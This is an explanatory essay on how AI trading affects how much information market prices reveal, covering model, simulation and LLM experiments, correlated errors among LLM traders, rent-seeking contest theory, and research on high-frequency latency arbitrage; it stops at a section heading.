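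Much of the second drop comes from investors who never bought the better system. The price now contains more of the public analysis, so when they retrain, they rely more on the price and less on their own clues. The precision falls to 1.99 if only they retrain, but stays at 2.27 if only the upgraded investors do.

The same price becomes more useful to people who can't do the analysis themselves, because it reflects some of the better systems' conclusions. Shimao compares two observers, one who can use only current indicators and one who can also use the earlier periods. Once advanced AI has spread, the first observer learns 36% more from the price than before, and the second learns 13% less.

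It also reduces the reward for buying a better system. In the simplest version of the model, Grossman and Stiglitz's formula again gives the value of an upgrade, with the basic system's variance in the numerator and the better system's in the denominator. When other people's trades have put much of the analysis into the price, the two variances are closer together and the upgrade is worth less.

### Model, simulation and market data

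Those results come from an imaginary economy, so their size depends on the numbers Shimao chose. To check whether their directions held, Shimao drew up 180 variations and dropped 33 that failed tests for a stable market. In all the remaining 147, the limited observer learned more from the price, the advanced observer learned less, and the gain from upgrading fell.

Shimao then ran a simulation in which neural networks learned to forecast from the market's own history. Investors traded on the networks' forecasts, and their trades set the prices on which the networks later retrained. Shimao varied whether none, half or all of one group, which made up 55% of the investors, used a large network instead of a small one. After six rounds of retraining, Shimao measured how much seeing the price improved an outside observer's forecast of the next dividend.

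| Change when the whole group has the better system | Calculated model | Simulation with trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of private information in the price | −16% | −8.5% |
| Help from the price to a limited observer | +36% | +12.4% |
| Help from the price to an advanced observer | −13% | −6.8% |
| Gain to an investor from upgrading | −56% | −44% |

The model column measures help as a reduction in uncertainty and the simulation column as a reduction in squared error, so only their signs can be compared. The simulation shows that the effects don't require perfectly rational forecasters. But it is based on three training runs, and in longer runs the networks were still changing after twelve rounds.

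Shimao looked for real-market evidence in American companies' earnings between 2018 and 2025. Two statistical models predicted how far each company's next earnings would differ from analysts' expectations. The simpler model used 14 facts about each company, and the more flexible one used 54. Adding the current share price, market value and latest monthly return cut the simpler model's squared error by 0.60% and the flexible model's by 0.14% across 58,807 forecasts. As in the theory, the price helps a forecaster less if the forecaster has already done more of the analysis. But both gains are tiny, and the data don't show which traders used AI or what private information they had, so they can't show that AI trading has made prices less revealing.

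In the last test, Shimao gave two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, company accounts from 50 anonymous cases and a made-up research estimate of each company's next earnings. Shimao then changed only the estimate and measured how far each model's forecast moved. When the models also had the company's past share returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less than the older one's. Without the returns, the gap was about half as large.

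This is the weakest part of the evidence. If public records replace private clues, adding the share returns should have made each model respond less to the estimate, but both responded more. In a separate check, the returns didn't improve earnings forecasts. In an earlier trial, most of the gap remained when Shimao substituted another company's returns. The newer model may simply treat research notes differently than the older one does.

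### Can AI traders pool what they know?

When AI traders have private information, other traders have to infer it from their trades before the price can reflect all of it. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can make these inferences. Three agents each received a private signal about a yes-or-no question, then traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. The three signals together determined the answer. An automated dealer was always ready to trade, and the instructions specified how far a given trade would move the price, so a failure would come from poor reasoning, not from a lack of trading partners.

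Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets at four levels of difficulty. In the two easier settings, the median price of the correct answer was almost 1. In the third it was 0.73, and in the hardest it was 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The hardest setting resembles a logic puzzle in which each player has to work out what the others have inferred from everyone else's actions. Letting the agents talk, giving them more rounds and telling them what had happened in earlier markets didn't help.

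In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They did better in the three easier settings but failed just as often in the hardest one. Their failures were less harmful because the price stayed near 0.5, so a firm could at least see that the market was uncertain. Weaker models had often settled confidently on the wrong answer.

People don't do this perfectly either. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets by Page and Siemroth, who found that prices reflected nearly all public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately. Human markets also seem better at incorporating old facts than at collecting new ones, and markets with AI traders may follow the same pattern.

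Traders' errors cancel only if they differ, and traders who use the same AI system may share its mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this by having ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent forecasters that N such traders are worth is

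N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.70, ten traders are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.37 independent traders. Adding more copies can't raise this number above 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43, and markets with up to 40 copies were no more accurate than markets with five. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one agent answering alone, a difference small enough to be luck.

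Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The correlation between models from different developers was only 0.40. At that level, ten traders would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

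Models with less similar errors aren't always preferable. In the larger version, the same training stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, and a price can improve if its traders become more accurate faster than they become alike. The experiment used quiz questions about common misconceptions, which have fixed answers and are likely to draw the same wrong answers from similar models. The agents had no private information and could not search for any. Forecasters that research the same event separately might differ more, although they would often find the same documents.

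If the correlations are similar in real markets, a price set by thousands of AI traders may deserve little more trust than a single AI forecast. A manager or lender could mistake that price for many independent judgements. Companies already cut investment when forced sales distort prices, and a mistake shared by many AI traders would be just as hard to recognise from outside.

### New facts or old ones?

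AI forecasters now get most of their information from public documents. The ForecastBench models that ran without search tools got almost all of their accuracy on market questions from the market price, so a trade based on such a forecast gives others little new information. On present evidence, AI trading mostly spreads analysis of existing facts.

Trading on public information can still be valuable, because hardly anyone may have noticed that information. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few traders on an American exchange could have done. If someone trades on that reading, others can learn from the price what the documents imply, including an aid agency that has no Amharic speaker.

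But the agency could also ask an AI forecaster directly for a few dollars and get an answer with sources, whereas a price comes with no explanation. Reading the price saves the agency at most the cost of getting the same analysis another way, and that cost is falling. However, if the supplier's unexpected orders aren't recorded in any document, analysis won't find them, and the price may be the only way a stranger could learn of them.

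AI trading is therefore likely to help some users of prices more than others. A small lender with no research staff resembles Shimao's limited observer and should learn more from prices as AI spreads. A company's managers already have its accounts and can buy the same AI tools as the traders. They lack what customers, suppliers and rivals know, and in Shimao's model the price conveys less of that.

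This conclusion depends on AI being better at reading records than at finding new facts. In Shimao's model, the quality of private clues is fixed, so better AI can only crowd them out. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper information of any kind makes prices more revealing. The two results are compatible because Shimao makes only one of two kinds of information easier to get. If AI agents also made it cheap to question hundreds of suppliers or inspect thousands of building sites, investors would have better clues to trade on, and prices could reflect more precise private information.

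## How much is spent on knowing first, and is it too much?

Traders pay for AI as long as it earns them more than it costs, whether it finds new facts or only brings them a fact shortly before their rivals get it. The trading firm Jane Street has agreed to pay about $13 billion over five years for AI computing, according to Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Economic theory suggests that traders spend too much on beating each other by a small margin, and too little on forecasts that others can copy and on correcting large, lasting errors in prices.

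### Spending to win a transfer

Competing for a transfer makes a community poorer, even though the transfer itself does not. The economist Gordon Tullock made this point in 1967 with the example of theft, which *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) retells. When a thief steals $100, the victim loses $100 and the thief gains it. But many thieves have spent time planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed, and they could have spent that time on useful work.

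Economists call this rent-seeking, which means using up resources to win a benefit instead of producing one. They have mostly studied it in politics, where companies lobby for a tariff or a monopoly. The term also fits the frost trader, who paid $5 for a forecast to take $42 from whoever sold the contract. The waste was only $5 because nobody else was trying to win the $42.

### A contest between equals

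Suppose *n* equally able firms compete for a prize V, such as the profit from being first to trade on next week's inflation figure. Each firm spends *x* on computers and analysts, and all of them together spend X. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total, so its expected profit is

(x / X) × V − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x) / X². The firm keeps spending until an extra dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

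V × (X − x) / X² = 1

Equal firms spend equal amounts, so X = nx. Substituting this gives

x = (n − 1)V / n²  and  X = (n − 1)V / n

Corchón derives this result in *The theory of contests* as a special case of a more general model. The table applies it to a $100 million prize.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
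| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $0.99 million | $99 million | $0.01 million |

If all ten firms cut their spending from $9 million to $0.9 million, each would save $8.1 million and still have a one in ten chance of winning. But a firm that made the cut alone would have only about a one in a hundred chance.

In Corchón's model, cheaper computing doesn't reduce the waste. If the price halves, each firm buys twice as much, spends the same amount, and has the same chance of winning. The waste is smaller if extra spending brings diminishing returns. If a firm's weight in the contest grows with the square root of its spending, ten rivals spend $45 million in total instead of $90 million.

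The waste is larger if the biggest spender always wins, which is closer to a race for speed such as latency arbitrage (profiting from prices that are out of date for a fraction of a second). A rival can beat any predictable budget by spending slightly more, so firms have to vary their spending unpredictably. Hillman and Long explain that the combined spending of equal rivals then equals the value of the prize on average, even if there are only two.

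Funds racing to know first waste less when the prize is worth more to one than to the other. Suppose it is worth $100 million to a large fund and $50 million to a smaller one that has less money to trade with. The large fund never needs to spend more than $50 million, and the smaller one spends nothing half the time. On average, the large fund spends $25 million and the smaller one spends $12.5 million.

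Corchón also lets firms choose between entering the contest and doing productive work. If productive work would earn each firm $1 million, ten firms enter, because at that number the contest pays no better. Together they spend $90 million and give up $10 million of productive work, so the community loses $100 million, the full value of the prize. If the prize rises to $400 million, twenty firms enter and spend $380 million.

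Tullock noticed that people spend much less on political rent-seeking than such models predict. Hillman and Long give two of his reasons. Politicians who answer to voters can't hand out favours openly, and members of a lobbying group share what they win, so each leaves the effort to the others. Neither reason applies to a trading firm, which keeps its own profits and needs no politician's favour.

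### A day sooner or a millisecond sooner

The contest model includes only the cost of winning. If other people also learn something useful from the winner's trades, the community benefits from having that information earlier.

Suppose ten firms compete every night for $100,000 of profit on frost contracts, so they spend $90,000 between them. A free and perfectly accurate public forecast comes out at dusk, but this is too late for growers, who need several hours to prepare, so they protect their crops every night. The firms' trades reveal a day earlier whether frost is coming, and each grower who reads the price saves an average of $14 a night. If 10,000 growers do this, they save $140,000 a night, and the social value is $140,000 − $90,000 = $50,000.

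Suppose instead that the public forecast comes out a day ahead, and the firms compete to trade on it a millisecond before everyone else. The growers get the forecast in time anyway, so they save nothing extra. The prize can be just as large, because it depends on how wrong the price is when the winner trades. If it is, the firms spend the same $90,000, and the social value is −$90,000.

Posner and Weyl, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Financial Regulation*, turn this comparison into a formula. When the price of an asset is too high, companies produce too much of it. The excess grows with the size of the error and with how long it lasts, and so does the harm. The harm also rises with the square of the error, because a bigger error means both more excess units and a bigger loss on each. A trader who corrects the price earns a profit that rises only in proportion to the error. The ratio between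 the two is

social gain / private profit = T × ε × g / (2 × l)

Here T is how many years the error would otherwise have lasted, and g is the error as a fraction of the asset's true value. The supply response ε is the percentage by which production changes in a year when the price changes by 1%. Liquidity *l* is roughly the share of the asset that traders can buy or sell before the price corrects. (The article's own formula leaves out the division by the true value, so it holds only when that value is 1.)

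Suppose a share's price is 10% too high, the supply response is 1 and traders can profit on 1% of the shares.

| The error would have lasted | Social gain for each $1 of trading profit |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $5 |
| 73 days | $1 |
| 1 week | 10 cents |
| 1 day | 1.4 cents |
| 1 millisecond | 16 cents for each $1 billion of profit |

Traders therefore have too much reason to correct small, brief errors and too little reason to correct large, lasting ones. Posner and Weyl conclude that speeding up trade on many small bets is largely wasteful, while too few traders try to end long-standing bubbles. They also expect traders to put too much effort into markets where prices hardly affect production, such as those for some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset).

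Getting a forecast a day earlier is worth very little in this table, although it was worth $14 to each frost grower. The formula assumes that chances to adjust production are spread evenly through the year, so few fall on any one day, whereas the growers all had to decide on the same night. An earlier forecast is worth most when people have to make a decision in the time gained.

### What the last dollar of expertise is worth

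Banks that underwrite junk bonds, which are the bonds of companies with weak credit, judge whether a company will repay and then sell its bonds to investors. Their expertise is therefore a kind of forecasting. *The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (Kurlat, 2019) estimates that an extra dollar these banks earn from this expertise comes with only 16 cents of social gain.

In Kurlat's model, owners know whether their assets are good or worthless, but buyers can't always tell. Because buyers end up with some worthless assets, they offer less than a good asset is worth. Some owners of good assets then refuse to sell, even though the buyers could make better use of those assets. A buyer who becomes more expert stops paying for some of the worthless assets. That saving is a transfer from the owners of the worthless assets. But the buyer now spends the money on good assets, which raises their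 price and persuades a few more owners to sell, and those extra sales are the social gain.

The ratio of social to private gain depends on three quantities:

r = η × (1 − (1 − f) / α)

- f is the share of purchased assets that turn out to be bad.
- α is the average value that buyers receive for each dollar they invest.
- η is the percentage by which sales of good assets rise when buyers have 1% more money.

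The fraction (1 − f) / α is the price of a good asset divided by its true value. In Kurlat's 2016 working paper, an early version of the same study, 9% of junk bonds defaulted. Underwriters earned a fee of 2.76% and another 1.86% from the bonds' rise on their first day of trading, so α was 1.046. A good bond therefore sold for 0.91 / 1.046 = 87% of its value, and the community gains the remaining 13% when one more reluctant owner sells. The third quantity, η, was 1.13. Multiplying 0.13 by η gives 0.15, close to the published 0.16.

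Estimating η is the difficult part, because it requires a change in buyers' money that is unrelated to the quality of the assets. Kurlat used the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert, which had more than 40% of the junk-bond market and went bankrupt in February 1990. A recession around the same time could have distorted the estimate in either direction. Using different years around the collapse gave ratios between 0.09 and 0.26, all far below 1.

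The working paper also estimated a ratio of 0.64 to 0.83 for venture capital, which funds young companies. Fund managers earned about 26% on their investments, although roughly two-thirds of the companies failed. Founders of good companies must therefore have sold their shares for only about 27% of their value, so persuading one more of them to sell would bring a large gain. The abstract of the published article reports only the junk-bond figure. The venture capital estimate assumes that good founders avoid selling shares because investors can't recognise them, which some researchers doubt.

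A ratio below 1 means that the last dollar banks spend on expertise is worth less than a dollar to society, but it doesn't show how much they overspend in total. If extra expertise quickly becomes more expensive, they may be spending only slightly more than the best amount. Kurlat's model also leaves out effects on people outside the deal, such as other companies that learn from a new business.

These estimates come from markets before modern AI, but the formula suggests where AI forecasts would be most useful. An AI system that recognises sound borrowers has a higher social return where lenders now treat them almost as badly as unsound ones than where sound borrowers already pay close to a fair price.

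### When traders spend too little

Whether dealers spend too much depends partly on whether their judgement encourages other people to produce better assets. *Cream skimming in financial markets* (Bolton, Santos and Scheinkman, 2015) starts with a market where it doesn't. Suppose half of all new companies are worth $100 and half are worth $50, and their founders don't know which kind they have. On a public exchange, every company sells for the average, $75.

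Some dealers now pay to learn which companies are good, and they privately buy 20 good ones out of every 100 companies. That leaves 30 good companies and 50 bad ones on the exchange, so the price there falls to $68.75. The exchange is the founders' alternative to selling to a dealer, so the lower price weakens their bargaining position. If a dealer and a founder split the difference, the dealer pays $84.38, compared with $87.50 when there were hardly any dealers. The dealer's profit rises from $12.50 to $15.62. Each new dealer therefore increases the others' profits, unlike in the contest model, where each new rival reduces them. Dealers spend money on learning without changing the companies' total value, so the community would do best with no dealers.

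The result changes if founders can work harder to build a good company. Dealers pay more for good companies than the exchange does, which rewards that work. Bolton and colleagues find that the number of dealers is then almost never the best one. If building a good company takes little effort, too few dealers enter. A few more would encourage many founders to build one, but most companies are already good, so the exchange price is high and dealers have little to gain by entering. If building a good company takes a lot of effort, good companies are rare and profitable to find, so too many dealers enter, even though founders hardly respond to the higher price dealers pay.

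In this model, cheaper information attracts more dealers. It also raises the income of existing dealers, provided their costs fall at least as much as the newcomers'. Bolton and colleagues suggest this is one reason pay and employment in trading both grew as computers became cheaper. Cheaper AI could have the same effect in private deals. On a public exchange, cheaper AI reduces the profit from a better system, because other traders can infer much of the analysis from the price.

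Traders may buy too little information when it leaks out through prices. If a trader's first order immediately revealed the frost forecast, the trader would earn nothing and wouldn't pay $5 for it, even if many growers could have learned from the price. Selling the forecast directly has a similar problem, because a probability is a single number that any buyer can pass on.

Bolton and colleagues say that Grossman and Stiglitz's model of public markets seems to imply that finance could be too small. In *The Allocation of Talent to Financial Trading versus Entrepreneurship*, Arnold and Zelzner extended that model so that talented people choose between trading and starting companies, and found that trading usually attracts too many of them. Informed traders make share prices respond more to news about the economy, so founders bear more risk when they sell their shares, and fewer people start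 companies. This is a form of the Hirshleifer effect, because the news arrives before founders have shared their risk with investors.

Nobody in that model learns from prices what to produce. Arnold and Zelzner therefore say that anyone who defends the movement of talent into trading should argue that prices improve production decisions, not only that trading makes prices more accurate.

### What trading firms are buying

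Jane Street's $13 billion contract is with Crusoe, which builds AI data centres. It covers clusters of advanced AI chips for training and running models, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). The contract costs an average of $2.6 billion a year, or about 7% of the record $39.6 billion that Jane Street earned from trading in 2025.

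Jane Street also has a data centre in Dallas and an agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave. In June 2026, 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* relayed a Bloomberg report that the firm wanted to build more data centres with a capacity of 100 to 200 megawatts. Ron Minsky, its co-head of technology, said it ran tens of thousands of AI chips, expected to have hundreds of thousands soon and wanted ten times as much computing overall. Rivals were also renting capacity, and some were trading second-hand chips.

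Firms are competing for people as well. Jane Street's machine-learning team has grown so much that it runs separate internships for research and engineering, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*. Two other trading firms, Optiver and Hudson River Trading, are building AI laboratories. McMurray writes that more computing power makes a firm a more interesting employer, so chips also help attract staff.

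Hiring these people deprives society of whatever they would have produced elsewhere. Arnold and Zelzner cite evidence that the share of male Harvard graduates working in finance 15 years after leaving rose from 5% for classes of the early 1970s to 15% for those of the early 1990s. But they also cite studies from Sweden and Britain that found no rise in finance workers' measured ability since the 1990s.

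Jane Street's spending probably buys some new information as well as priority. The firm plans to use the new data centres to train models that predict asset prices. It holds some positions for hours and others for weeks, and it is trying to hold them longer. A trade that lasts weeks depends more on a good forecast than on a fast connection. McMurray explains that trading firms also use language models to find useful signals in messy material such as satellite images. If a firm learns from such images that a harvest is failing and trades on it, food importers can see the price rise weeks before the official figures come out.

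The same images can also give some buyers an advantage without increasing supply. Bolton and colleagues describe commodity dealers who use satellite imagery to judge how much each producer can deliver, then make private deals with the safest ones. This leaves the other buyers with riskier producers.

Duplication reduces the social return further. When ten firms analyse the same images, the first to trade may give the market new information, but the other nine mostly add cost. Kurlat notes that it would be more efficient for one bank to acquire the expertise and manage everyone's money, if that bank could be trusted and could handle the work.

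The invented numbers in the table of price errors give a rough idea of how demanding the social test is. If Jane Street's models corrected errors that would otherwise have lasted a week, each dollar of profit would bring 10 cents of social gain. A contract that costs $2.6 billion a year would then have to produce about $27 billion a year in extra trading profit for the community to break even, while the firm would break even at $2.6 billion. But not all of the firm's revenue is a transfer, because part of it pays for a service. Jane Street is a market maker, which means it stands ready to buy and sell whenever other people want to trade, and better predictions may let it offer them better prices.

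## What did the speed race in stock trading show?

Nobody outside Jane Street can tell how much of its AI spending only helps it win races against other firms. Researchers have measured such races in high-frequency trading, where computers trade automatically and firms compete by thousandths or millionths of a second to act first on news they all get at almost the same moment. In London in 2015, these races made up about a fifth of share trading and cost other investors about half a penny for every £100 traded. Automated trading has also made shares much cheaper to trade, but most of the drop in cost came before firms raced over millionths of a second.

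### How to snipe a stale quote

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that stand until someone accepts them or the traders who made them cancel. Suppose a share is worth $10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 500 shares at $9.99 and to sell 500 at $10.01. An investor who wants to buy immediately pays $10.01, one who wants to sell immediately gets $9.99, and the market maker earns 1 cent a share from each.

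Now the price of a stock-index contract jumps in Chicago, and every trading firm's computer calculates that the share is worth $10.05. The market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 is now a stale quote. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while five rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 4 cents on each of 500 shares, or $20, and the market maker loses $20. Traders call this sniping. The other four orders and the cancellation fail.

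Hirshleifer's corn speculator profited from knowing something that nobody else knew, but a sniper can profit from public news. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced this profit to the exchange's rules. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so even if six firms receive the same news at the same moment on identical equipment, one message has to come first. If one of the six is the market maker, its cancellation arrives first only one time in six.

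Market makers recover these losses from ordinary investors by quoting worse prices. Suppose two investors trade between one 5-cent jump and the next, and let *h* be the distance in cents between a quote and the share's value. For each share on offer, the market maker collects 2h from the investors, and a successful sniper gains 5 − h. With *N* equally fast firms, each sniper can expect (5 − h)/N. The market maker can expect 2h − (5 − h)(N − 1)/N. Firms will post quotes only if that pays as well as sniping, which happens when

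2h = 5 − h

so h is about 1.67 cents. The number of firms has dropped out of the equation, which means that more competition doesn't give investors better prices. Without sniping, the market maker in this example could quote $10.00 and break even.

The two investors together pay 3.33 cents for each share on offer, and the six firms divide that money. Any firm can get more of it by buying a faster connection, so its rivals have to buy one too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because every firm pays for speed with money that comes from investors. As in the contest model, the spending mostly determines which firm gets the money.

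### Shorter opportunities, same profit

Budish and colleagues tested the idea on a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund, SPY, that trades near New York. Both follow the same 500 American shares. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute but hardly at all over a millisecond, because one always moves first. A firm that trades before the other price catches up can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one.

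Between 2005 and 2011, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 as firms became much faster, but the median profit on each unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. Budish and colleagues estimated the reward for being fastest at about $75 million a year for this one pair.

Traders spent heavily to win that reward. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a private cable that opened in 2010, cost $300 million, and cut a signal's travel time between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. By the end of that year, a rival network was sending signals by microwave, which travels faster through air than light does through glass fibre.

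The result was different in cryptocurrency, a newer market. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied traders who profit by making two linked trades in quick succession. On Binance, a large exchange, the gap between the two trades was typically 70 to 80 milliseconds at first and later under 10. Profit per opportunity also fell, which the study interprets as a sign of growing competition. So a speed race can reduce the profit from each opportunity, though these traders still had to pay for speed.

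### Counting races in London

Public market data show trades and standing offers but leave out failed orders, so researchers who use them can see who won a race but not whether anyone else competed. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found Chicago futures trades a few microseconds (millionths of a second) apart. Its data could not establish whether one trader was reacting to another, both were reacting to the same news, or the exchange was releasing orders in batches. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) counts an opportunity whenever the midpoint between the best buy and sell quotes jumps more than a cent past the previous best quote. This measures how often quotes went stale, but not how often firms raced to trade on them.

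Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, avoided the problem with data that no researcher had used before. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The 2.2 billion messages include the exchange's replies to traders who tried to buy, sell or cancel too late.

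Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and their messages were so close together that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest trader needed another 29 to respond. Messages further apart than those two times combined did not count, and the limit was never more than 500 microseconds.

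The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have come as close together as they do in a race only one to four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

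Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 share's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. A typical race had about three participants, nearly all trying to snipe a quote. One of them succeeded in about 90% of races, and the quote's owner cancelled first in the other 10%.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both race wins and race losses. They took 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit. Four of the six took five times as much as they provided, while the other two spent more of their effort on posting quotes. Slower participants outside the six had posted the other 58% of the quotes. They tried to cancel in fewer than one race in ten, probably because they learned that their quote was stale only after someone had accepted it.

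### What the races cost investors

The average race was worth about £1.85, or roughly half a tick, the smallest amount a share's price can move. But there were about 71,000 races a day, so firms won about £132,000 a day. That is 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading in these shares, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. At the second rate, sniping costs an investor about 53 pence on £10,000 of trades and a pension fund about £53,000 on £1 billion.

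Investors in the sample paid about 3.2 basis points to trade immediately, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ending the races would cut this cost by 0.53 basis points, or 17%.

They also measured how far prices moved against the people who had posted quotes. By that measure, races accounted for about a third of the cost of trading. The figure is higher because it counts the full price movement, whereas a sniper keeps only what is left after paying the quoted price. Market makers earned about 0.2 basis points on trades outside races and lost about 1.8 on trades in races. The six fastest firms lost almost as much as the others when snipers hit their quotes.

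These results depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. A wide window includes firms racing with slower equipment, but it may also include traders reacting to each other.

| Messages count as a race if they arrive within | Share of volume in races | Cost as a share of all trading | Fall in trading costs without races | Worldwide prize, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% | $2.3 billion |
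| Time needed to react (main estimate) | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% | $8.4 billion |

### From London to the whole world

The last column is the basis for the widely quoted figure of $5 billion a year, which is extrapolated from the London data. On days with more trading, firms won proportionally more from races, and trading volume alone explained 81% of the daily variation in their winnings. Aquilina and colleagues therefore multiplied the 0.42 basis points (0.0042%) by the value of trading on the world's stock exchanges. This gave $4.8 billion for 2018, which implies about $114 trillion of trading. Allowing for how much prices moved in each country gave $4.7 billion. In 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy trading, the estimate was $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

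The method assumes that sniping is as common, relative to trading volume, in Tokyo and New York as in London. In America, the same share trades on 16 exchanges, and a price change on one can make quotes stale on all the others, so the true figure there may be higher. The total also leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and private trading venues known as dark pools. But some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volume they report, which inflates the estimate. The study covers nine weeks on one exchange more than a decade ago, so $5 billion is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

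This figure also measures the size of the prize, not the amount firms waste by spending to win it. In the contest model, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of the prize, but nobody has published what these firms spend.

Part of what high-speed traders spend goes to the exchanges, which sell them fast data feeds and space for computers beside the exchanges' own. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites research explaining that exchanges have been slow to change their rules because they earn money from selling speed.

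*Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) examines the official best price that American regulators define across all exchanges, which slower traders see later than faster ones. The paper attributes the $5 billion to any system that ranks orders by arrival time, while critics of high-frequency trading sometimes blame particular regulations for the whole sum. Delays in seeing prices can make sniping very reliable without making it lucrative. In dark pools that use stale reference prices, fast traders are on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades, according to research that the paper cites. An earlier estimate put the potential profit in British dark pools at only about £4.2 million a year.

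The industry's lobbyists have called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, while the writer Michael Lewis called the market rigged. Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views. A household saving for retirement can ignore a cost of half a basis point, but large funds pay noticeably more to trade, and a few firms make enough money from the races to have a strong interest in keeping the current rules.

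### When rain slows the fastest traders

The London study calculates what would happen without races, but bad weather between Chicago and New York created something closer to an experiment. In 2011 and 2012, a small group of firms sent signals between the two cities by microwave, about 30% faster than by cable. Heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route interrupted the microwaves, and the firms switched to the cable that others used.

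Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used rain to compare trading with and without the speed advantage. When it rained, prices in New York reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later than usual, matching the difference in travel time between the two routes. People with standing offers also lost up to 6.7% less to better-informed traders, and trading costs fell by up to 5.2%.

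Weather can also affect traders' moods, which might change how they trade. The 2016 draft of the study checked for this by looking only at rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms are based, and the results held. The draft used records from 83 weather stations at 15-minute intervals and examined up to 100 funds. Heavy rain or snow was falling somewhere along the route in about a sixth of those intervals, so the findings do not rest on a few storms.

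In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company began selling the latest Chicago prices to anyone who subscribed. Trading costs and losses to faster traders fell again, this time for good. Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, argued that the study supported the industry, because wide adoption of fast technology had removed the speed differences that raised costs.

Unequal speed caused much of the harm in this case, as Harts says, but equal speed doesn't end sniping, because the exchange still has to process one message first. In London in 2015, the six leading firms were close enough in speed to beat each other regularly, and the races still cost investors money. The technology was also widely adopted only after firms had paid for several networks that followed nearly the same path.

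When rain disrupted the microwave links, information arrived two milliseconds later and trading became cheaper. Nobody who uses share prices to decide what to build or grow could have noticed the delay, so the links had little social benefit to offset their cost.

### What automated trading improved

High-frequency traders also post quotes, more cheaply than people did on trading floors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises early evidence that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites a study by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, who found that fast traders tend to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary errors. It also cites a study that found prices reflect news about the whole market sooner on days when fast traders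 are more active.

Speed can also protect market makers, who hold shares between the time one investor sells and another buys. A market maker who can cancel an outdated quote quickly takes less risk and can offer better prices. In Sweden, Brogaard and colleagues found that market makers were the main buyers of the fastest connections, and that trading became cheaper as a result.

These findings are compatible with the rain study because both sides of a race can buy speed. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange helps market makers update their quotes but also exposes them to more snipers. Trading becomes more expensive only if news arrives often compared with ordinary investors' orders, which is more likely for funds that follow a major index than for the shares of a small company.

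Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets brought clear improvements, and object only to the speed race. The timing supports them, because most of the fall in American trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms measured their lead in microseconds. The benefits of automation are therefore weak evidence of the value of the last few microseconds of speed.

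*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* says it is impossible to add up every gain and loss from fast trading. It is easier to compare the gains and losses from sniping alone, because a rule could end sniping without ending automated trading.

### How far the lesson carries to AI forecasters

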